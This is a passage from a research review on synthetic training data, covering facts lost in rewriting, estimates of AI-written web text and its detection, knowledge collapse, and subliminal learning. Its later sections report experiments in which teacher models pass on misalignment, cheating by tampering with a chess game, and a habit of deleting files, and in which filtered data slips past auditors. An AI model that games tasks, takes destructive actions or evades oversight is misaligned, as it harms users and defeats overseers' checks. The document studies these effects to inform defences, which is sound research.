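| Articles with 20–99 facts | 82.6 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Articles with 100 or more facts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 82.5 |
| Facts in lists and tables | 72.9 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| Facts about secondary people, places and organisations | 73.4 | 79.9 | 83.6 |

Rewriters tended to omit specifics, mentioning an award but not its individual winners, or reducing an exact date to a year. AFCS is an imperfect remedy, since about 6% of the facts it extracted from a hand-checked sample of 500 articles were wrong.

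Wang and colleagues then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. On PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 25.7% with WRAP, 26.4% with the Nemotron-CC prompts and 29.8% with AFCS. The model therefore gained knowledge even from rewrites that omitted many facts. Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained further on the original articles, so it cannot show how much knowledge was lost through rewriting.

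A model trained on synthetic data may also lack facts that were not in the source documents. The makers of SYNTH asked their largest model about 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles they had not used. It declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of subjects in the training sources, and the accuracy of its checkable claims fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model of similar active size, declined only 7% and was 81% accurate. *It's All Training* presents this narrower knowledge as a consequence of controlling what the model learns. The frequent refusals make the gaps less dangerous.

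There is much less evidence about languages other than English. Su and colleagues worked only with English, as did Niklaus and colleagues. About a fifth of SYNTH is in other languages, mostly a handful of European ones, but its makers chose the source articles with English-speaking Wikipedia contributors in mind. A model could learn to discuss those subjects in French or German and still know little about what French or German speakers write about.

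Synthetic data can make styles narrower or more varied, depending on the generator and the instructions. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 mathematics problems written by Qwen 3 began with the same label, while SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, produced 1,897 different openings. Only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs in a smaller sample contained complete solutions, yet models trained on its data performed better. The researchers attribute this to variety, though SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks may also have helped. Rewriting can also make a rare style common. DatologyAI estimated that conversation makes up less than 2.7% of web text, so question-and-answer rewrites expose a model to far more of it.

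### From one generation to many

Kang and colleagues trained one generation of models and explicitly leave longer-term effects open. They found that a model can learn faster from a mixture containing another model's rewrites, but they did not test what happens when that model becomes the next rewriter or its output becomes the next set of source documents.

WRAP kept about 61% of the facts in the densest articles. If developers rewrote the rewrites and each round kept the same share, about 23% of the facts would remain after three rounds and about 9% after five. The loss would probably slow down, because facts prominent enough to survive one rewrite are more likely to survive the next. The omissions would not compound if developers rewrote the original articles each time.

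Some newer methods also use the original text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes making several rewrites of each web page and training on them together with the original. The rewrites average 708 tokens and the pages 1,243, so one rewrite probably leaves something out, but another may include what it omits.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) presents SynPro, a method that generates training text in repeated rounds. When a model stops improving, the developers adjust the generator to write material the model has yet to learn. They reward the generator for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the current model. It then produces new text from the same human documents, which the developers add to the existing training data. Keeping old data and starting from human documents should make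 lasting degradation less likely, although a faithful text can still omit facts.

Su and colleagues expect each generation of models to write better training data for the next. The tests of generator size cast some doubt on this, since larger and more capable models did not reliably write better training text. But the results also mean that developers need not replace the rewriting model with each generation. They could keep a small one trained mostly on human text and apply it to original documents. Its errors would persist but would not build on those of later models.

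## AI-written text on the web and its effect on new models

Developers know which texts a model wrote when they generate training data themselves, but they can't be sure when they collect it from the web. AI-written pages have multiplied since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Estimates of their share range from a tenth to a half, mainly because researchers count different pages.

### How much of the web is AI-written

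*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram, an AI-text detector, scored each page from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and the study counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing or substantial editing. By this measure, AI had written or substantially edited 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample. In early 2026 the rate was about 9% on .com sites, 5% on .org, and 1% on .edu and .gov.

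The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was very little AI text online. Pew Research Center, the US organisation that ran the study, attributes these early flags largely to detector error. If the error rate is still 1%, false alarms account for roughly a tenth of the flags in July 2026. At that rate, they could account for all the flags on .edu and .gov sites. The early error rate on those sites was lower, between about 0.2% and 0.6%, so some real growth in AI text there is possible. However, the .gov figure for early 2026 comes from only about five flagged pages out of 669.

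Detectors also miss AI text, which pushes the estimate the other way. The share of pages a detector flags is

true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

With 10% of pages flagged and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share is about 9% if the detector catches all AI text, but about 18% if it catches only half. Pew also ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but high agreement is expected when most pages are human-written. After a standard correction for chance agreement, the score was 0.61 out of 1. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, each must have left unflagged more than a third of the pages the other flagged. The overall trend is therefore much more reliable than the result for any one page.

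Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, Pew's rate was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and they aren't a random sample, so the 35% may not hold for all new pages. Blog posts and news articles probably carry dates more often than shop listings or restaurant home pages, and AI-written text may also be more common in articles.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35% of new web pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled English pages from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for the period from August 2022 to May 2025. For each page, they took the earliest copy and classified its longest paragraph if that had at least 100 words. Pew's figure is also 35%, but it is an average over pages from more than three years, so the exact match is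 partly a coincidence. The two studies also used detectors from the same company, so they could share errors.

The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl, including those in list form. Averaging the results of three AI detectors, Graphite found that articles written mostly by AI made up 36% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and stayed at about 50% from early 2025 to early 2026. Graphite suspects that growth stopped because such articles do poorly in search results. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors also missed fewer than 2% of AI articles on average, but Graphite measured this on unedited text from three models. If writers have started to edit AI drafts more heavily, the plateau could be partly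 due to AI text that the detectors no longer catch.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for both false alarms and misses. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. For each detector, they used snapshots from before ChatGPT to estimate the false alarm rate by language, type of site and length of text, and labelled test texts to estimate the miss rate by language. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

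| Source | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages in that group | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words, mid-2025 | 35% |
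| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | 50% |

Most of these figures are consistent when old and new pages are counted separately. A crawl contains many pages from before 2022, which lower the overall share of AI text. Even with AI text steady at 50% of new articles, its share of all pages can keep rising, because each new batch moves the total closer to 50%. But this doesn't explain why the rise has sped up. AI text may be spreading to kinds of pages that Graphite leaves out, or people may be using AI to revise old pages.

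The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with little text, which leaves about 58% of the pages in the archive. Even if none of the excluded pages contained AI text, leaving them out would raise Pew's figure only to about 17%. The correction for missed text probably explains some of the rest. Pew also used Common Crawl's ready-made text files. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built a training set from the same archive and found that these files contain a lot of menu text and other boilerplate (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). Human-written menus around an AI-written article could lower its score. Pew's 10% therefore seems too low for pages with substantial text, but any estimate of the true figure depends heavily on the correction.

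AI text is least common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least-connected group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least-connected groups account for about four-fifths of the growth. The figure for .edu and .gov pages is about 6%, well above Pew's 1% but far below the 29.5% for .com. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text than these averages suggest.

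### Whether AI text has harmed new models

The most direct way to look for harm is to train the same model on crawls from different years. Hugging Face did this while building FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token training set from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The company's online report, *FineWeb*, describes training two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each snapshot, 192 in total, using 27 billion tokens per model, and comparing their average benchmark scores.

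The most recent snapshots did well. The researchers wondered whether AI text was helping, so they counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until spring 2023, then rose steeply. The researchers concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even improve small models, but that much larger training runs could turn out differently.

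This is evidence against an early catastrophe, but it doesn't rule out slower damage. The newest snapshots date from spring 2024 at the latest, and Pew flagged fewer than 5% of .com pages from that period. Snapshots also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Some gave much worse results than others, and the researchers could not explain why. Their benchmarks mostly test common sense and school subjects, but theory predicts that rare facts disappear first.

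*TiC-LM* (2025) extends the comparison over time, though it was designed to study how models can be kept up to date. It describes training models on 114 monthly sets of Common Crawl text in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. Models trained only on new data lost much of what they had learned about the older web, and mixing in earlier data was essential to prevent this. So when a model trained on a recent crawl predicts older text badly, the cause may not be AI contamination. Neither experiment includes crawls from 2025 or 2026, when AI text spread fastest.

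In a very small test, *SynthSentry* also found no harm. It fine-tuned a small language model on a collection that was 70% synthetic but included eight invented facts. The model learned all eight when the synthetic text came from repetitive templates and seven when it came from another language model. However, the collection was so small that the model saw each fact many times and could memorise it, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model would learn a fact that appears once in a huge crawl.

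The rising scores of new models also do not settle whether AI-written web text harms them. Models have improved enormously while AI text has spread, so any damage has been too small to cancel out other progress. But developers have also used more computing power, better training methods and more reinforcement learning, all of which could hide a loss from poorer web data. Scores can also rise because test questions leak into the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) points out that training collections have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, so they are likely to contain more test questions. Even close paraphrases of test questions can raise a score without improving the model's wider ability. A falling score would be just as hard to interpret, since the crawl or the training recipe may have changed.

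A better test would start from one recent crawl and replace its AI-written pages with human-written pages on the same subjects from the same period. Training identical models on both versions and testing them on obscure facts would isolate the effect of AI text, although the test would still depend on a detector to find the AI-written pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of text pages are still free of AI writing, so the web is far from a closed loop. However, how much real data a model needs depends partly on whether the errors in the remaining pages persist.

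### Keeping AI text out of training data

To build FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues removed adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English, discarded repetitive or badly formatted text, and removed near-duplicates. None of these steps checks who wrote a page or whether its content is true.

Even meaningless text can pass the filters applied to training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. It builds sentences by picking words that often follow one another, producing claims such as the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch". One of these pages ended up in a released version of FineWeb, where the language classifier had scored it 0.985 for English. When the researchers reproduced the filters, only 3.0% of the archived maze pages passed, but a well-written page with false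 claims would probably pass far more easily. The researchers recommend checking whether content is correct or where it came from.

Filtering can also bring a model's preferences into a human-written collection by removing pages the model would rate poorly. Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, by having Meta's Llama 3 70B grade about 500,000 pages for educational value and training a classifier to predict the grades. The classifier discarded 92% of FineWeb. Models trained on the remainder did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but stricter filtering significantly lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense.

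The surest way to avoid text from modern chatbots is to use old archives. The date of a crawl is more reliable than the date printed on a page, because a copy made in 2021 cannot contain anything ChatGPT wrote. Old copies also give researchers human text for measuring a detector's false alarms, as Visokay and colleagues did. But they contain nothing about later events, so developers still need new pages. Training on both old and new crawls keeps the original data in the training set, and the *TiC-LM* results suggest that it also helps a model retain what it learned earlier.

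Developers can use a detector to filter new pages, but whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the pages are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. In a set of 1,000 pages with 240 written by AI, it removes 228 AI pages and about 15 human ones, which seems acceptable. If only 10 of 1,000 university pages are AI-written, it removes nearly all 10 and about 20 human ones. If developers used this filter everywhere, it would wrongly remove the largest share of pages where human writing is still most common.

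Error rates also vary with the type of text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports a detector that scored 97% on a standard benchmark, but detectors of this kind did substantially worse on unfamiliar subjects and on text from unfamiliar models. Visokay and colleagues found that another detector, Binoculars, caught only 15% of AI text in their non-English tests. Dolezal and colleagues report perfect accuracy for Pangram on passages of more than 50 words, but they used only 20 AI and 20 human texts for each range of lengths, so they could have missed an error rate of several percent.

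SynthSentry screens whole batches of documents instead of single pages. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models' predictability scores for each text differ. The scores usually differ more for human text. The tool then calculates how much the batch differs from a sample of text that people wrote before chatbots were common.

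The detector's threshold was meant to wrongly flag 5% of clean text. With a threshold based on 15 reference documents, the detector wrongly flagged 21.1% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, which is naturally repetitive. With a threshold based on a separate pool of 100 documents, the rate fell to between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six kinds of text. That is a large improvement from a simple change, but most of the "human" documents in this test came from templates, and the test used a simpler substitute for the detector's three language models.

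Another test measured how often the tool gave a random AI-written document a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 81% to 97%, depending on which model wrote the text, and 82% to 96% when the scoring models excluded relatives of that model. Each comparison used only 12 human and 12 AI documents. The full check is also slow, and would take roughly 155 to 294 days to process a billion tokens on one processor core without optimization.

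Removing too much text can also remove facts the model should learn. In SynthSentry's test with invented facts, deleting the highest-scoring 60% of the collection did no harm. Deleting 75% removed some of the facts, and the model then recalled six of the eight facts in one version and five in the other. A developer who doesn't know how much of a collection is synthetic can't easily tell how much to delete.

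Dolezal and colleagues suggest attaching cryptographic records to texts to show that a person wrote them, since writers can easily get around the hidden marks that some AI systems put in their output. But a person can write an article whose substance comes from a model. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best movies of all time, then writes an article about its list. A detector would correctly classify the prose as human, even though the article would add another copy of the model's answer to the web.

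### Whether public knowledge is narrowing

If many people publish similar AI answers, the web could lose variety even if no model gets worse. Dolezal and colleagues tested this by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of pairs of pages. AI pages were about a third more alike than human ones, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical, though both groups were still very varied. Months with more AI text also tended to have more similar pages overall (a correlation of 0.47) and a more positive tone (a correlation of 0.56).

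The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or similarity of style. In their US survey, about 75% of people agreed that they were meeting more false information as AI content spread, and 83% that individual writing styles were disappearing. The measurements don't rule out either problem. The researchers had people check claims taken from the pages and counted as errors only those that reliable sources contradicted, so a page that left out important facts would look accurate. Their measure of style, shared three-letter sequences, was crude. The study's significant results are also less firm than they look, because anything that has risen steadily since 2022 will correlate with the spread of AI text.

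Pew's figures show changes in wording on dated pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent, Oxford commas rose by 63%, and the use of words typical of AI text, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. Sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, to 2.4 per 10,000 words. Quirks from a single developer's models could spread this way too. But these are changes in style, and text can become more uniform in style while still containing the same facts. Some of the change may also come from people who have picked up these habits in their own writing.

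*How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge* describes Peterson's model of "knowledge collapse", in which knowledge could narrow even if no AI system retrains on its own output. The model represents true knowledge as a bell-shaped curve with wide tails, which stand for specialised and unusual ideas. Each person can pay full cost for a sample from the whole curve or pay less for one from AI, which covers only the middle. Public knowledge is a smooth curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples.

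If AI leaves out 5% of the true curve, 100 samples bought at full price contain five unusual ideas on average, with a 0.6% chance of containing none. If 60 of the samples come from AI instead, the average falls to two and the chance of none rises to about 13%. People choose the discounted AI samples because they consider only their own benefit, though everyone loses some variety. The Decoder reports that in Peterson's simulations, a 20% discount on AI content left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount.

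In *How AI Is Narrowing Our View of the World*, Peterson says that the damage is smaller if people recognise the value of unusual sources and keep looking for them, if AI systems don't feed on one another's output, and if their answers represent the full range of knowledge. The simulation assumes that AI answers leave out the tails, so it isn't evidence that real systems do.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a different route. When people work hard to learn something for themselves, they also add a little to the general knowledge that others can use. AI that gives good personal advice reduces their reason to make the effort. In the extreme case, according to Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), society's stock of useful general knowledge gradually disappears. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*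 (2026) accepts that the risk is real, but objects that the result depends on how strongly people cut back their effort, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did not measure. They also assume that AI cannot create general knowledge itself, which is increasingly hard to defend.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied AI answers are. The researchers gave 27 models 200 kinds of request, such as writing an essay, about each of 155 topics. Another model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated an effective number of claims, which accounts for how often each one appears. Four equally common claims count as four, but if one makes up 85% of the answers and the others 5% each, the effective number is about 1.8.

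By this measure, answers became substantially more varied over about three years of model releases in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. This goes against the simplest prediction from model collapse, though the trend may be due more to changes in training than to the state of the web. Every system's answers were still less varied than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. On country-specific topics, the models' knowledge matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language, so the loss of variety may be worse for some countries.

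Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones, and small models tend to make more mistakes. More variety therefore does not always mean more knowledge, so the improvement over time may not reflect more knowledge either.

Giving a model search results made its answers more varied, but this benefit depends on what the search finds. *RAG Collapse* reports simulations in which a model retrieved its own earlier answers and its responses became less varied. As more pages repeat what models have said, people and models that search the web could find the same few answers more often, even in articles that no detector would flag as AI-written.

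## Experiments on traits passed from one model to another

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated subliminal learning in the paper *Subliminal Learning*, by passing a fondness for owls from one model to another through lists of numbers. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, and other groups have since tested what causes the effect, how far it reaches and how to prevent it. The effect is a problem for auditing because developers often filter synthetic data and assume that a student model cannot learn what the filter has removed.

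### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues began with two copies of the same model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They instructed one copy, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so that only numbers and punctuation remained. They then fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on these lists without showing it the instruction about owls. Finally, they asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

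A student model fine-tuned on numbers written by a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* paper. A student whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time. This control rules out fine-tuning on numbers alone as the cause. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code.

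A more worrying version used a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers. Students trained on its numbers began to give harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless, but the student still became misaligned, unlike students of aligned teachers.

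To check whether the filters had missed anything, Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked language models to look for signs of the traits. Neither method reliably found any.

### Why shared starting weights matter

After training on numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a student based on the same model picked up the teacher's preference, but a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did not. Preferences did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in both directions, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved set of weights.

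A theorem in the paper helps explain this pattern. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that the teacher then takes one small training step, Δ, in the direction that strengthens a trait fastest. Now give both models any input, such as a list of numbers. Their outputs differ by about

J × Δ,

where J is a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes a small step to match the teacher's output, its weights move in proportion to

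Jᵀ × J × Δ,

where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. To find out whether the two steps point the same way, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results. The total is the squared length of J × Δ, which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. Any movement in the teacher's direction also strengthens the trait, although the training input had nothing to do with it.

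If the student starts from different weights, it has a different table, and its step mostly reflects the many other differences between the two models. The total can then just as easily be negative as positive, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers doesn't particularly push it towards owls.

Cloud and colleagues saw the same effect in a small image classifier. The student learned from a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, although its training data included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

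The theorem covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that the two directions stay aligned as training continues. The theorem also does not strictly apply to the owl experiment, because that teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions.

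### What carries the trait

Simon Schrodi and co-workers traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that leaving these positions out of training removes most of the effect.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside the student. A model processing text produces long lists of internal numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in one direction. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote, nearly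 all of the effect disappeared. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the effect.

This account also predicts which preferences students will learn. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not learn these preferences from numbers either. The account gives another reason why the effect is weak between different models. A vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks, and this side effect differs from model to model.

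It is less clear why animals and numbers are connected inside a model. One early proposal was that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of a certain number also raises that of "owl". But Schrodi and co-workers found that the effect persists without the entangled numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect more broadly to accidental links in the weights. If meaningful links were responsible, noise should have weakened the transfer, but adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made it stronger.

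Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how the signal builds up. They scored each number sequence by how much more probable the teacher's biased instruction made it. A sequence's score correlated only weakly with the effect of training on that sequence alone (0.05 to 0.27). But when they trained separate students on groups of sequences with different average scores, a group's average correlated strongly with its student's movement after 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85). An auditor could therefore examine every example closely and find none that has much effect on its own.

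### How brittle the effect is

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that trait transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

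Whether a student showed the teacher's trait also depended heavily on the instruction that accompanied the question. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student with a standing instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". The student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default instruction.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, shows that the training settings explain the result about rank. With a tuned learning rate (the size of each training step) and up to a million examples, the preference passed at every rank and also when all the weights were trained. Repeating the same 10,000 examples did not work as well as adding new ones. The effect therefore also occurs without LoRA, but needs much more data. The reply does not dispute the finding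 about prompts.

Shared starting weights also help traits pass between models but are not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of trials on small models whose training histories could be compared. The table shows how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and how large the rise typically was in those cases.

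| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is usually tiny when the training data are numbers. Liu and colleagues found the same with larger models, even when they chose the sequences that should have affected each student most. Training on numbers from a misaligned Qwen model made another Qwen model give malicious responses 45% of the time. The rate stayed below 1% in all six pairings of different models.

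The outcome changed when Tang and colleagues had student models write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of this transfer is less mysterious because the teacher's probabilities for animal names had changed. When the researchers excluded those names in a related test, almost nothing passed from a model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

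### Related traits, skills and cheating

A student can also pick up a trait close to the teacher's instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities as a favourite and measured how the student's probability for all 30 changed. Numbers from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The teacher's favourite gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance among 30 candidates. But in 75.3% of cases, at least one other answer gained more, so a test for the exact trait could miss much of what the student learned.

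Preferences like these are simple traits, since a one-line instruction can make a model favour owls. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested whether a skill can also pass between models. They trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. This teacher then answered unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed any exchange that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining 11,000 answers reached 59.8%. With a more standard form of LoRA it reached 44.1%, while a student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. Nemotron, a model from a different family, did not improve when trained on the Qwen teacher's answers.

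These results are hard to explain with a steering vector alone. The best vector the researchers found raised accuracy to 48.8%, but it got none right when a letter appeared more often than in the teacher's training examples. The best student got 11.1% of those cases right. Blank and colleagues' account probably explains preferences better than skills.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether cheating passes from teacher to student, using a chess environment where a model could win only by tampering with the game, such as by overwriting the position on the board. A teacher that cheated in nearly every episode wrote 100,000 number sequences, and they trained three students on them. The students cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the untuned model. Students trained on numbers from the original model, or from teachers altered at random, did so in at most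 7.3%. Each student played only 64 episodes, but all three students' rates (62.5%, 62.5% and 50%) were far above those of the controls.

The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the written numbers. In another experiment, the skill was predicting the outputs of an arbitrary small neural network. A student trained on the probabilities learned it, but one trained on the teacher's written text learned only the format of the answers. An auditor who reads the written sequences sees only part of what students trained on probabilities learn from.

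In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The teacher model tended to delete files and accounts when a milder action would do. They recorded it doing harmless tasks, discarded every record that mentioned deletion, and trained a student on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the student's first choice was destructive 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

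The filter may have left a clue in the data, because it kept between 64 and 245 of every 400 records from the biased teacher but almost all of those from the control teachers. Dang and colleagues warn that checking examples one at a time can miss a pattern that filtering creates across the dataset.

### How close the tests come to production training

Most of these experiments differ greatly from ordinary production training. The teachers have strong, artificial traits, the students usually start from the same weights as their teachers, and the data often consist of a single kind of text. Dubiński and colleagues note that production datasets are larger and more varied and may contain material related to the trait. They think this could strengthen the transfer, but did not test it. Data from other sources could instead dilute the signal.

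Tang and Yen (2026) came closer to normal practice in *Imprinting*, where the teachers answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. The teachers were two versions of Qwen3-32B, one made more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Tang and Yen kept only questions that both versions could answer correctly and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models improved at the subject matter. Tang and Yen then gave them workplace scenarios that required a choice between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people.

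Granite, a student from a different model family, avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. Divergence tokens made up about 2% of the answers, but excluding them cut this gap from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the differences were smaller, and Granite showed almost none. Still, correct answers to ordinary questions can shift a student's behaviour even when its base model differs from the teacher's, which the number experiments gave no reason to expect.

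A trait may pass from teacher to student even when the student sees no text from the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge model. The student still picked up the judge's hidden trait, but this stopped when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and another's. Developers who use a model as a verifier could therefore pass its traits to the model they are training.

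### What auditors can do besides read the data

People who read training data can still find false statements, dangerous instructions and open references to a trait. But finding none of these is weak evidence that the student will not acquire the teacher's traits.

Auditors can sometimes learn more from the statistics of training data than from reading it. In the Pythia models that Tang and colleagues used, random numbers drawn with the biased teacher's frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the effect, even though their order carried no information. An auditor who also had numbers from an unbiased copy of the teacher might notice that the frequencies had changed, but not learn which trait had changed them. This would work less well on the OLMo models, where the random numbers kept only 5% to 36% of the effect. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger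 chat models, so the order matters more there.

The simplest precaution is to give the student a different base model from the teacher's. This stopped most of the transfer through numbers and all of the measurable transfer of letter counting, but *Imprinting* shows that it is not a complete defence. It also prevents developers from using one fine-tuned model to write training data for another version of the same base, which is common and convenient. Rewriting the teacher's answers with a second model is no substitute. Tang and Yen found that the effect survived rewriting and that the second model could add its own tendencies.

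A developer can apply the base-model rule only with a record of which model produced which data. The developer can also use that record to trace the affected students if a teacher later turns out to have a harmful trait. Text scraped from the web usually has no such record.

Behavioural tests can detect a trait whatever its source, but they can also miss it. Nief and colleagues' student hardly ever mentioned wolves under the wrong prompt. In one run described in the LessWrong reply, the student's probability of answering "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps before the word began to appear in sampled answers. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a habit of answering in French only when the prompt contained a female name. The student did this for 23.5% of such prompts and never otherwise, so a test without female names would have found nothing. Cloud and colleagues are especially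 concerned about models that behave well only when they are being tested, and call for checks that examine more than behaviour.

Developers can limit an unwanted trait during training if they already know what it is. Liu and colleagues penalized the student model whenever it moved too far in the direction of a chosen trait, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with almost no loss of performance on the main task. The method doesn't protect against traits that nobody has anticipated.

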